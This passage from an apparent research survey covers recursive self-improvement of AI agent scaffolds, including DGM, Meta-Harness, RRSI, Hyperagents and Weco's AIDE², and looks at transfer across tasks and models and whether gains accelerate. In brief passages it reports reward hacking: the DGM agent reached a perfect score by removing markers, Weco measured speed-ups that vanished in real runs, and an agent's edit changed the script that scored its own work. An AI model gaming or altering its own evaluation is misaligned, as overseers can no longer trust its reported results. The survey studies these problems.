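No benchmark can directly score a new research paper, but people have already judged many old ones, so RQGM uses those judgments to test its reviewers. This works best when new work resembles old work. An unusual idea may have no close match among the judged papers, and its value may become clear only years later. Acceptance is also an imperfect goal for research, because reviewers can accept a well-written paper whose results are wrong.

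Good design presents a similar difficulty. For Wahi's code ratings, senior engineers scored 15 projects, disagreed at first on some of the scores, and settled them by discussion. A judge tuned on those 15 projects matched 80% of the engineers' scores exactly, but only 51.9% across all 54 projects, so it did not reliably reproduce their judgement even on a modestly larger set.

When a program can check only part of the work, a loop can still improve that part. It can test whether a paper's code reproduces its figures, or whether a new feature leaves old ones working. These checks rule out some bad results, but a loop that optimises only for them does not select for important questions or designs that people will find easy to use. Someone has to judge those qualities often enough that the loop does not spend many rounds optimising a poor substitute.

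### What people still supply

In all these systems, people choose the goal, provide the tests or past decisions that represent it, and set the budget. RQGM's main runs were limited to 12,288 evaluations, and each edit was limited to $25 and 20 minutes. Its agents could rewrite their own editing procedure but not the scoring software.

This help makes the process less independent, but the agent can still make improvements of its own. A hidden test can reject a bad editing tool without showing the agent how to build a good one. If the agent writes a better tool and the test confirms it, the agent has designed that tool to a standard set by people, much as a programmer designs software to a customer's requirements.

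The agent contributes less when people also supply part of the method, such as DGM's fixed procedure for diagnosing failures. RQGM's agents developed more of the method themselves. RQGM's code reviewer began with a short general instruction, and the search later added a rule that every rejection must describe a specific case where the patch fails.

Letting the agent control the standard as well would make it more independent but its success harder to interpret. An agent that can redefine the goal can count any change as progress, much as the DGM agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping one part of such a system that the agent cannot change and that can evaluate and stop the rest.

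## Whether the gains carry over to new tasks and other models

A sound evaluator can show that an edited scaffold works on the loop's own tasks with the loop's own model. People who adopt the scaffold will give it other work and, sooner or later, another model. Let S(θ, Σ, D) be the average score of model θ with scaffold Σ on tasks of kind D. The gain from editing Σ₀ into Σ₁ is then

g(θ, D) = S(θ, Σ₁, D) − S(θ, Σ₀, D)

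and it can change, or turn into a loss, when either θ or D changes.

### Three tests of transfer

Researchers test whether a gain carries over in three ways:

- *New tasks of the same kind.* The model and D stay the same, but the search has never used these tasks. A gain shows that the scaffold does more than store answers. It may still depend on features of the benchmark, such as the format of its tasks or the preferences of its grader. HGM's agent passed this test on 207 unseen problems.
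- *A different kind of task.* D changes. A gain shows that the edits fixed a problem that also occurs in other work.
- *A different model.* θ changes, while Σ₁ stays exactly as it was. A gain shows that the edits make up for a weakness that both models share.

In *TTHE*, a DeepSeek model's scaffold that had been adapted to one batch of database questions helped two other models on the same batch. It raised GPT-5.5's score from 36% to 68% and MiMo V2.5's from 32% to 56%. Because the questions were the same, this result doesn't show whether the scaffold helps with other questions.

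### Meta-Harness: one agent designs a scaffold for another model

In Meta-Harness, Claude Code running Opus 4.6 has access to the code, scores and full run records of every earlier scaffold. It searches these files with ordinary shell commands and writes a new scaffold for a different, fixed model. The system then tests the new scaffold and adds the results to the files. No formula determines which scaffold to build on. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds, and in the most demanding setting, Claude Code read a median of 82 files per round.

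Lee and colleagues tried this on three kinds of task, starting with text classification, where GPT-OSS-120B was the fixed model. On new texts from the three datasets used in the search, the best scaffold reached 48.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the strongest human-designed method, and added less than a quarter as much text to the context window as ACE did. On nine datasets that the search had not used, it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE and 67.0% for the model with no examples. These datasets covered new subjects, but the task was still text classification, so this result falls between the first two tests.

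The second scaffold helps a model with olympiad mathematics by looking up similar problems in a collection of more than 500,000 solved ones. Lee and colleagues chose it based on its results with GPT-OSS-20B, then tested it on 200 new problems with that model and four others. The other four gained about 5.1 points on average, from 1.6 for GPT-5.4 mini to 8.7 for GPT-5.4 nano. Much of the gain came from having any examples to work from, since ordinary keyword search raised the average across all five models by 3.4 points, compared with 4.7 for the evolved scaffold.

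For programming, Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. With Opus 4.6, the resulting scaffold scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the human-designed scaffolds that the search started from. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores were 37.6% and 33.7%. Lee and colleagues checked the code for text copied from the tasks, but these scores do not measure transfer.

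Two other teams have since run three such tests of Meta-Harness, and it lost points in each. In *TransHarness*, Xia and colleagues ran it on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where it gained 2.0 points. The same scaffold lost 4.1 points on DeepSWE, which shares no code projects with those tasks. *Harmony Harness* reports that, on two benchmarks for writing secure code, the scaffold Meta-Harness evolved on one scored below the starting scaffold on the other, by 3.6 points in one direction and 10.0 in the other. Both teams ran Meta-Harness as a rival to their own systems, so they may not have got the best results from it.

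### Why a useful edit can lower the score elsewhere

*TransHarness* includes a short calculation that helps explain such losses. Let p be the success rate of the old scaffold on the new tasks, r the share of its failures that the new scaffold turns into successes, and q the share of its successes that the new scaffold breaks. The net gain is

Δ = (1 − p)r − pq

which is positive only if q/r < (1 − p)/p. When the old scaffold solves half the tasks, q only has to be smaller than r. When it solves 90%, q has to be less than a ninth of r. An edit that interferes with working behaviour therefore does more damage the better the agent already is.

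On DeepSWE, the starting scaffold solved 73.2% of tasks. In 12.7% of all paired attempts, the Meta-Harness scaffold succeeded where the starting scaffold had failed, and in 16.8% it failed where the starting scaffold had succeeded. The corresponding figures for Xia and colleagues' own system were 13.0% and 9.7%, a net gain of 3.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.4 to 8.8). Some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance.

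Their system adds checks at particular moments, such as just before the agent submits its work, that prompt it to compare the work with the task's requirements. When the checks prescribed a specific correction instead, the score fell from 76.4% to 65.5%, well below that of the starting scaffold. A correction learned on one task is often wrong for the next, while a reminder to look again lets the agent work out what the current task needs.

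### RRSI: limits on what the search can keep

In *RRSI*, short for "regularized recursive self-improvement", Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this kind of overfitting while leaving every part of the scaffold open to editing. In machine learning, *regularisation* means keeping a system from fitting its training data too closely. RRSI restricts both the edits the model proposes and those the search keeps.

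One restriction is a shrinking edit budget. In round t of T, a new version of the scaffold may contain at most

b(t) = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

separate edits, rounded to a whole number. In the coding search, the limit fell from four edits to one over 20 rounds. Early versions can combine several ideas, while late ones change one thing at a time, so the loop can tell which edit caused a change in the score.

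Before each version is tested, a model acting as critic reads the changed code and rejects the version if it contains task names, answers or other content specific to the benchmark. After testing, the search compares each gain with the variation between repeated runs of the unedited scaffold. Even a gain larger than this variation must justify the extra tokens the version uses. In the coding search, each extra success allowed 25% more tokens, beyond a base allowance of 10%. A version with seven extra successes could use up to 185% more, and the search accepted one that used 130% more.

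The last restriction is a pruner. If edits to some part of the scaffold, such as its memory, have produced no gain for four or five rounds, the pruner lists that part for deletion.

Across the three kinds of work in the study (coding, office work and engineering design), scores rose on all five benchmarks that the searches had not used. The largest of these gains was 4.7 points, on a set of professional tasks called JobBench. The largest gain on a benchmark used in a search was 14.1 points, from 64.6% to 78.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. That scaffold gained 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, or 11 of its 500 problems. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gains on these two benchmarks were 6.0 and 1.8 points.

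For office work, the team evolved the scaffold on legal tasks and also ran the search with some or all of the restrictions removed:

| Search | Legal tasks used in search | New legal tasks | Three other office benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting scaffold) | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| No restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| No limits on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
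| No limits on acceptance | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

All four searches gained about two points on new legal tasks, but their results differed on the other benchmarks. The unrestricted search scored highest on its own tasks but gained only 0.6 points on the other benchmarks, compared with 3.9 for RRSI. When Xia and colleagues repeated the full search, the average on the other benchmarks was 43.7, so the result does not depend on one lucky run. However, RRSI's scaffold uses 55% more tokens than the starting scaffold, which may explain part of its gain.

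The team also looked at what the searches wrote. Meta-Harness, run on the same legal tasks, added a mandatory 730-word procedure that restated how the benchmark grades answers. TTHE added about 8,500 words of instructions, including about 1,000 that apply only to marked-up documents, and its final scaffold scored lower than the starting one on the other benchmarks. RRSI accepted only four edits, which make the agent read its finished file and check for gaps, such as a figure from the source documents that is missing from the result.

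The critic's contribution is harder to determine. In the coding search, it rejected only one of 38 versions outright, for a mislabelled edit rather than benchmark-specific content. The model that proposes edits may have avoided such content without the critic, and no experiment removed the critic alone.

### One scaffold for five kinds of task

Another way to discourage narrow edits is to evolve one scaffold on several kinds of tasks at once, as Qiankai Xu does in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*. One fixed model, running in the scaffold, solves the tasks and then edits the scaffold, so each edit also changes how the model makes the next one.

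The starting scaffold is a 49-line file with a shell tool and a basic loop. In each of five rounds, the agent attempts 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks: command-line work, bug fixing, a simulated phone, questions about Treasury documents, and customer service at a bank. It then reads all the records and rewrites its code. The limit on added lines falls from 500 to 100 over the five rounds. A new version replaces the old one if it runs and stays within the limit, with no comparison of their scores.

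In the first of three runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the code grew from 49 lines to 279, 343, 394, 414 and finally 430. The average scores on held-out tasks from the five benchmarks were:

| Model | Starting scaffold | After five rounds | Commercial scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% (Codex) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | 54.3% (Claude Code) |
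| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | 54.8% (Codex) |

The gains varied widely between tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 18.0 points on command-line tasks and 7.3 on bug fixing, but its scores on the other three benchmarks barely changed. On five benchmarks that the search had not used, its average rose from 58.5 to 70.9. Nearly all of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where its score rose from 34% to 90%. There, the agent searches about 100,000 saved web pages, and a broad search can return far more text than the context window holds. The starting scaffold passed all of that text to the model and crashed on 65 of 100 tasks. The evolved scaffold shortens long output, and it solved 57 of those 65. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be chance.

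This suggests that an edit helps wherever the problem it fixes occurs. Oversized output can crash any agent. A fix for this that the agent developed on other tasks raised the score by 56 points on a benchmark where these crashes were constant, but by almost nothing where they were rare.

Edits can also do harm where the agent has not looked. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote code that deleted old parts of long conversations, including the user's requests. It mistook the resulting confusion for pointless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar mistake in two later rounds on a new benchmark, Claw-Eval. Its score on Claw-Eval tasks involving images or video rose by 10.4 points, but one new rule ended a task as soon as the agent messaged the user. On the phone benchmark, 20 held-out tasks require more work after a message. The agent had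 solved eight of them before those rounds and solved none afterward. Xu had included some old tasks in the rounds to prevent such losses, but none that required work after a message.

### Why a scaffold can suit one model and not another

Models make different mistakes and use the same tools differently. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compares two models in the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 used the scaffold's own editing command for 37.0% of its recorded file operations, while GPT-5.5 used it for 0.5%. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote short Python scripts instead (69.0% of its operations, compared with 4.6% for Opus). A better editing command would therefore often help Opus but almost never help GPT-5.5.

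When *SEAGym* (2026) swapped evolved scaffolds between two models, each scaffold helped its own model and hurt the other. The scaffold evolved with GLM raised GLM's score by 7.3 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6. The one evolved with GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.5 points and lowered GLM's by 7.3. The paper's explanation is that a gain transfers when the second model fails in ways similar to the first.

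In other cases, a scaffold developed with one model also improved others. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports that a scaffold evolved with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a scaffold developed with GPT-5.3-Codex raised the scores of all six other models on Terminal-Bench by 3.8 to 23.3 points. RRSI's coding scaffold, evolved with Gemini 3.5 Flash, raised the score of the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 11.2% to 14.6%.

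A scaffold built for one model can improve another, but one built specifically for that second model may help more. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a paper on software security, a scaffold built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma-4-31B's score by 24.5 points, while one built for Gemma raised it by 32.2. The Muse scaffold lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 12.2 points, so edits that help the model they were made for can hurt another.

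### What happens to old edits when a stronger model arrives

A new model may already do what an earlier scaffold edit was written to achieve. If the scaffold includes an instruction to run the tests before finishing, and the next model does so unprompted, the instruction only takes up context or causes a redundant check. *DarwinX* (2026) calls such leftover edits dead weight.

Some parts of an agent's scaffold should stay useful longer than others as models improve. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) separates parts that compensate for a model's weakness, such as detailed step-by-step guidance, from parts that manage context or divide up the work. Stronger models tend to make the compensating parts unnecessary. But every model has a limited context window, so a rule that shortens very long output remains useful as long as some tasks produce more text than fits.

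Several measurements show gains shrinking as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares elaborate human-designed scaffolds with the minimal mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. The advantage of OpenHands fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet, and that of SWE-agent fell from 9.6 to 4.1. This is partly because a stronger model leaves fewer failures to fix, but OpenHands also removed a smaller share of those failures. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of the problems, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, so OpenHands removed about 29% of the remaining failures. With Claude 4 Sonnet, it removed only 16%.

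For an evolved scaffold, *StarHarness* (2026) offers the closest comparison. It reports results for a scaffold evolved with GPT-5.4 and then used unchanged with GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks of business and IT work. The last two columns divide each gain by the failure rate with the starting scaffold:

| Benchmark | Gain, GPT-5.4 | Gain, GPT-5.5 | Failures removed, GPT-5.4 | Failures removed, GPT-5.5 |
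|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench | 35.0 points | 27.9 points | 58% | 57% |
| AutomationBench | 26.1 points | 25.3 points | 61% | 63% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 20.4 points | 10.7 points | 27% | 17% |

On the first two benchmarks, the scaffold removed about the same share of failures with both models, so its edits were still nearly as useful with GPT-5.5. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the edits helped less with GPT-5.5, but the model also ran at a higher reasoning setting there, which may have fixed some of the same failures.

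The benefit of a scaffold does not always shrink as models get stronger. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares scaffolds on questions that require a general assistant to use tools. Among the Claude 4 models, the choice of scaffold mattered most for Opus, the strongest, on the harder questions. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a ten-model comparison in which stronger models benefited less from a richer scaffold when fixing bugs, but more when doing open-ended work in a code project. Harder work may give a strong model more chances to use what the scaffold provides.

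Results for weak models are mixed. In *HarnessX* (2026), the weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained the most, including 18.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. But *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) found that weak models gained little because they often failed to load a stored skill or follow it properly. The results may differ because some edits, such as automatically shortening output, take effect whatever the model does, while a skill helps only if the model loads and follows it.

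*DarwinX* notes that its experiments do not measure how much of an evolved scaffold carries over to a new model, or how many rounds of editing the new model then needs. The answer determines whether people have to pay for a search once or at every model release. Repeating the search is at least affordable for a small scaffold. Xu's five rounds cost $23 to $650, depending on the model and run, and usually took 9 to 14 hours.

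## Whether the agent gets better at improving itself

If people have to repeat a search for every new model, it matters whether one search also produces a better improver for the next search. Researchers can't tell this from rising task scores, so they have to compare the improvers directly.

Let R(I, Σ, k) be the gain that improver I achieves when it starts from scaffold Σ and may write k new versions:

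R(I, Σ, k) = S(best of the k new versions) − S(Σ)

If I₀ is the original improver and Iₜ the evolved one, skill at improving has grown when

R(Iₜ, Σ, k) > R(I₀, Σ, k)

with the same model, evaluator and spending limit on both sides.

To be compared fairly, both improvers must start from the same agent. Suppose I₀ takes an agent from 40% to 50%, and Iₜ then takes it from 50% to 56%. The second gain is smaller, but I₀ had already fixed the easy faults. If Iₜ could have taken the original agent from 40% to 55% in the same number of attempts as I₀, it is the better improver. Both improvers must also stay fixed during the test, or I₀ could upgrade itself halfway through. The tasks should be new to both, since an evolved improver may carry notes about tasks it has already seen.

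The Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments come close to this test. The full system gained more than the version with a fixed improver, but the comparison is between two whole searches, which differed in the agents being edited as well as in the improver. Clade metaproductivity, which HGM estimates, has a related problem. An agent can have strong descendants because it edits well, or because its own code is a good base to build on.

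*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) adds another control: a simple search for better answers to each task, on the same budget as scaffold evolution. Earlier studies had not made this comparison. On long games, which leave plenty of room for improvement and give detailed feedback, evolution beat the search by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on a set called EdgeBench. These wins show that editing the scaffold was a good use of the budget, but the improver itself may not have improved.

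### STOP: an improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues made an early comparison of improvers in *Self-Taught Optimizer* (STOP, 2023). Their improver is a short program that takes another program s, a function u that scores programs, and a language model. The first version, I₀, asks the model for several better versions of s and returns the one that u scores highest.

Since the improver is itself a program, it can also be its own input. That requires a way to score improvers, and STOP uses the average score of the programs that an improver produces:

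û(I) = average of u(I(u, s)) over a set of tasks

The first round of self-improvement is then I₁ = I₀(û, I₀). Later rounds apply each new improver to itself in the same way.

With GPT-4 as the fixed model, the evolved improvers wrote better programs on average than I₀ did. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell. A likely reason is that a model that writes a faulty improver has to use it in the next round, so errors carry forward.

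GPT-4 often replaced the simple "ask several times and keep the best" method with established search techniques, such as a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of programs and combines the good ones. Its training data presumably included these techniques, so the gain came from putting existing knowledge into the improver's code. The tasks were small algorithmic problems with quick automatic scores, far simpler than repairing a large software project. Zelikman and colleagues do not call the result full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

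### Hyperagents: an improving procedure that can edit itself

STOP scores improvers on how well they improve programs. DGM scores its agents on programming tasks and assumes that agents that program well are also good at editing their own code. *Hyperagents*, which first appeared in March 2026, points out that this assumption fails for other kinds of work. Learning to write better poems, for example, does not make an agent better at changing its own code.

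A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The *task agent* does the work, and the *meta agent* edits the program, including its own code. Both start out simple. The task agent calls the model once and returns the reply. The meta agent has a shell, a file editor, the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left. Its one-line instruction tells it to modify any part of the code.

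The full system, DGM-H, keeps DGM's archive and uses a similar formula to choose parents. The meta agent replaces DGM's fixed procedure for diagnosing failures, but in the main experiments it cannot edit the formula for choosing parents or the scoring.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, DGM-H went from 8.4% to 26.7% in 80 rounds, a gain of 18.3 points. DGM had gained 16.5 points from a higher start. The researchers then ran DGM-H for 100 rounds on two other tasks at once. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In the other, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot during training. During the search, the agent wrote rewards for walking forward. In the final test, it had to write a reward that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible.

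| System | Paper decisions predicted correctly | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0% | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 71.0% | 0.372 |
| DGM-H with the original meta agent throughout | 0.0% | 0.213 |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0% | 0.116 |
| DGM, adapted by hand to each task | 59.0% | 0.348 |

These are medians of five runs on held-out tasks. DGM-H's lead over the hand-adapted DGM is not statistically significant, but its lead over the version with a fixed meta agent is significant. The comparison with the fixed version is again between whole searches.

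The starting agent got no papers right because its answers were not in the required format. A program that always wrote "reject" would have done better. Part of DGM-H's gain therefore came from learning to format answers correctly. In a typical run, the original meta agent failed to produce an agent that could do so.

### Moving the meta agent to a new task

*Hyperagents* also reports an experiment that fits the test described above. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper decisions and robot rewards and gave them an unrelated job: building an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent stayed fixed and had 50 rounds. The measure, which the paper calls imp@50, is the rise in held-out accuracy from the starting task agent to the best new one. To separate the two parts of a hyperagent, the team tried every combination of old and new:

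| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 points | 0 to 13 |
| Original | Evolved | 10 points | 0 to 56 |
| Evolved | Original | 62 points | 55 to 66 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 63 points | 54 to 63 |

In the first and third rows, two improvers have the same starting agent, model and number of attempts. The evolved meta agent gained 62 points and the original gained nothing. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM had done well on the first two tasks, but they also gained nothing when they moved to mathematics, so what they had learned did not make them better at improving an agent for a third task.

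The evolved meta agents had built tools to track their own work. One logged the score of every version and compared the average of the last five with the average of the previous five. Another kept written notes between rounds. One note recorded that version 55 judged papers with 63% accuracy but accepted too few, that version 64 was more balanced at 61%, and that the next step was to combine the two. When version 66 accepted 94% of papers, the meta agent noted that the last change had over-corrected and wrote stricter grounds for rejection. None of these tools is specific to papers or robots, which probably explains why they were useful for mathematics.

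The size of the gain is harder to interpret. All the starting task agents scored about zero on mathematics, and the original one again failed because of its output format. Fixing the format produces a large gain at once, but a meta agent that misses the problem gains nothing in 50 rounds, however skilled it is otherwise. The evolved agents must also have graded fairly well, since they reached 63%, not far below the 67% of ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by people. Starting both meta agents from a working grader would better test how they handle harder faults.

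Longer runs suggest that the advantage is mainly speed. When the meta agents could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, those that started from evolved hyperagents reached 64% and those that started from the original reached 61%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The original meta agent had caught up, or nearly so, by improving itself during the run.

The team also paired an evolved meta agent with ProofAutoGrader as the starting task agent. After 200 rounds, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. This shows that the search can improve a grader that is already strong, but it does not show how well the original meta agent would have done from the same start.

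### AIDE²: a research agent that rewrites a research agent

Both STOP and *Hyperagents* began with very simple improvers. Weco AI, which builds research agents, tested one against an improver that people had developed over two years. Its system, AIDE², became public in July 2026, and the company described it in full that September in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a measure to improve, such as a model's prediction error. It edits the code and checks the results until it has spent a fixed amount of money, then submits one solution. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades and rewrites the best one so far. The rewrite replaces that agent if it earns a higher grade.

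The grade is the average score of the agent's solutions on private data. The research agent sees only public scores while it works, so a solution that fits the public data too closely lowers the grade. The budget is fixed, so an agent cannot raise its grade by spending more. The tasks cover machine learning, contest-style optimisation problems and the design of scaffolds for other agents. The inner agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

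The first research agent, AIDE₀, was a stripped-down version of an existing Weco system. The outer loop ran for eight days and accepted seven of the 99 rewrites it proposed. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by AIDE_human, Weco's production agent. In two further runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

AIDE_human also ran the outer loop throughout. Each accepted rewrite became the next agent to be edited but never did the editing. Because the improver did not change, the rising grade in this run is evidence only about the research agents.

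That evidence is good. Weco tested four agents on benchmarks that had played no part in the search. The subscripts give the step at which an agent appeared, and the figures after ± are standard errors:

| Agent | ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | MLE-Bench (machine learning) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | FML-Bench (research code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
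| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| AIDE_human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Both evolved agents beat AIDE₀ on all four benchmarks. AIDE₈₅ clearly beat AIDE_human on the contests, tied with it on research code, and scored too close to it on machine learning to tell which was better. The weather forecasting benchmark was unlike anything in the search. The evolved agents found much the same improvement to the forecasting program in all three runs, while AIDE_human found a comparable one in at most one run. But this benchmark has only one task.

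Some of the gain comes from making more attempts on the same budget. AIDE₀ includes the full history of its attempts in each request to the model, so its requests keep growing. AIDE₈₅ sends a short summary, which made its requests 7 to about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. The savings pay for more attempts on the three benchmarks with a spending limit. FML-Bench limits the number of steps instead, and AIDE₈₅ still scored 4.9 points higher than AIDE₀ there.

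AIDE₈₅ also searches differently from AIDE₀, which always builds on its highest-scoring solution. AIDE₈₅ divides its effort among five styles of solution, from cautious edits to complete rewrites, and every five steps it continues the best solution in a different style. Not all of its new code is useful. One rule was meant to guard against choosing a solution with a lucky score, but when Weco replayed the held-out runs, it found that the rule had never changed a choice.

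To measure reward hacking, Weco had the agents speed up small GPU programs. The agents saw how fast each program ran by itself, and Weco then tested how much of the speed-up remained in real training runs. The fall from 55% to 32% is a fall from about 21 cases to about 12, out of 38. AIDE_human's 39% would be 15 cases, which is too close to AIDE₈₅'s result to separate the two. AIDE₈₅ also included a fix to a scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. The fix was legitimate, but it means that an agent's edits could affect how the system scored its work.

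### The ignition test

Weco then tested whether an evolved agent was better at driving the outer loop, and called this the *ignition test*. AIDE₄₇ drove the loop in three runs and AIDE_human in three others. All six runs lasted 50 steps and started with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to improve.

The average final grade was 0.780 in the runs led by AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 in those led by AIDE_human. The AIDE₄₇ runs got close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the AIDE_human runs. Weco calls the result inconclusive because three runs per agent are too few given how much the runs varied. More runs, with held-out tests of each final agent, would have cost too much.

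A tie with AIDE_human is still of some interest. AIDE₄₇ descends from a much simpler agent, and the search selected it for research tasks, only some of which involved improving other agents' scaffolds. Yet it ran the loop about as well as the agent that had produced it. The test did not include runs with AIDE₀ in charge. Without them, nobody can tell whether the agents became better at improving scaffolds between AIDE₀ and AIDE₄₇, or whether Claude Opus 4.7 would have done equally well in any reasonable scaffold.

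There may also have been little room left to improve. All the averages ended near 0.78, as did the original eight-day run. If that is close to the best score possible on these tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, two improvers of different skill would reach about the same score and differ only in how fast they got there.

A news digest from AI Agent Store (2026) listed Weco's July announcement as a claim of "Level-1" recursive self-improvement. The September paper uses "recursive self-improvement" for a loop in which each accepted rewrite becomes the next agent to be edited. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* uses a stronger definition, which requires a better way of producing updates. The September paper claims repeated gains in research efficiency that carry over to new tasks. It doesn't claim that the evolved agent is better at making improvements, and it treats accelerating returns as a hypothesis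 that depends on passing the ignition test. On the five-level scale of *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents*, the eight-day run fits level 3, because the agent that wrote the changes stayed the same.

### HarnessDev: the model as a builder of scaffolds

If the model matters as much as STOP suggests, it makes sense to measure how well each model makes improvements. In HarnessDev, a benchmark from September 2026, a model builds a working scaffold and then revises it using feedback from tasks.

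The scaffolds that models built were worse than mature human-made ones for programming and for search and research, but as good or better for writing and machine-learning experiments. This may be because people have spent years refining scaffolds for programming and search, leaving less room for improvement. Costs varied widely.

Revision was less reliable. *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) reports that HarnessDev's gains shrank or turned into losses on held-out tasks, and it had similar results with scaffolds for checking chip designs. Some revisions helped one outcome and hurt another. Models also added mechanisms that the rest of the scaffold could never reach, which had even less chance of having an effect than AIDE₈₅'s idle rule.

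The results depended strongly on which model ran the finished scaffold, so a model could look like a good improver because its scaffolds happened to suit the model that ran them. To compare improvers fairly, researchers have to run all their scaffolds with the same model, and preferably repeat the comparison with several other models.

### Whether the gains can accelerate

An improver can get better without progress speeding up, because the difficulty of fixing the remaining faults may grow faster than the improver's skill. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects something like this for AI development as a whole. Lambert accepts that AI already helps to build better AI and expects rapid progress, but argues that a runaway process would need three things: a loop that continues on its own, bigger improvements from each new model than from the last, and no growing losses. Lambert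 thinks friction will undermine all three, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

One source of friction is that agents are best at research with a single number to improve, such as a model's error on a test set. A lower error does not always make a model more useful to people, and the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert puts over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. Adding agents and computing power also leads to more repetition. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake" underlies these points. He argued that further progress becomes harder as scientists understand intelligence better.

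Lambert is writing about companies that train new models, but the same frictions appear in loops around a fixed model. HarnessDev's revisions often improved one outcome while worsening another. In AIDE²'s eight-day run, five of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first 50 steps and two in the next 50. The improver never changed in that run, so the results cannot show whether recursion would have prevented the slowdown.

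The best reply comes from *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, which also accepts that research yields less as spending accumulates, but gives this as the reason to improve the research process itself. Gains grow if the remaining problems become 10% harder each round while the improver becomes 15% better at solving them, and shrink if the two figures are reversed. A complexity brake alone therefore doesn't rule out acceleration, and experiments are needed to find out which rate is higher.

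The experiments also partly weaken the objection that the gains are narrow. AIDE²'s agents improved at weather forecasting without practising it, and the tools that a meta agent built for paper decisions and robot rewards also helped with mathematics. But a program could score all of these tasks, so the results don't address Lambert's point about the kind of usefulness that no single number captures. The ignition test could have directly supported the reply, but it ended in a tie.

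Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Who evaluates the evaluator*, write that these systems usually improve for a while and then plateau. They say the height of the plateau generally depends on how good the system is and how well people measure improvement. The September 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* found no reliable acceleration. It likewise lists the quality of feedback as a central constraint, along with edits that interfere with each other and a lack of independent checks. *Hyperagents* also states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

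To show acceleration, researchers would have to find that each new improver, starting from the latest agent with its easy faults already fixed, gains more than the previous one did. In the notation above, R(Iₜ, Σₜ, k) would have to rise with t. Comparing two improvers from the same starting point is not enough to show this. An ordinary benchmark cannot measure rising gains for long, because an agent that already solves 90% of the tasks can gain at most ten percentage points, however skilled its improver is. Researchers would need a supply of harder tasks and enough repeated runs at each stage to distinguish rising gains from chance.

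## How far a fixed model limits the gains

Even an improver that keeps getting better could run out of useful edits, because every scaffold it builds relies on the same model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give a short mathematical argument that a fixed model sets an eventual limit, but that progress towards the limit need not be smooth.

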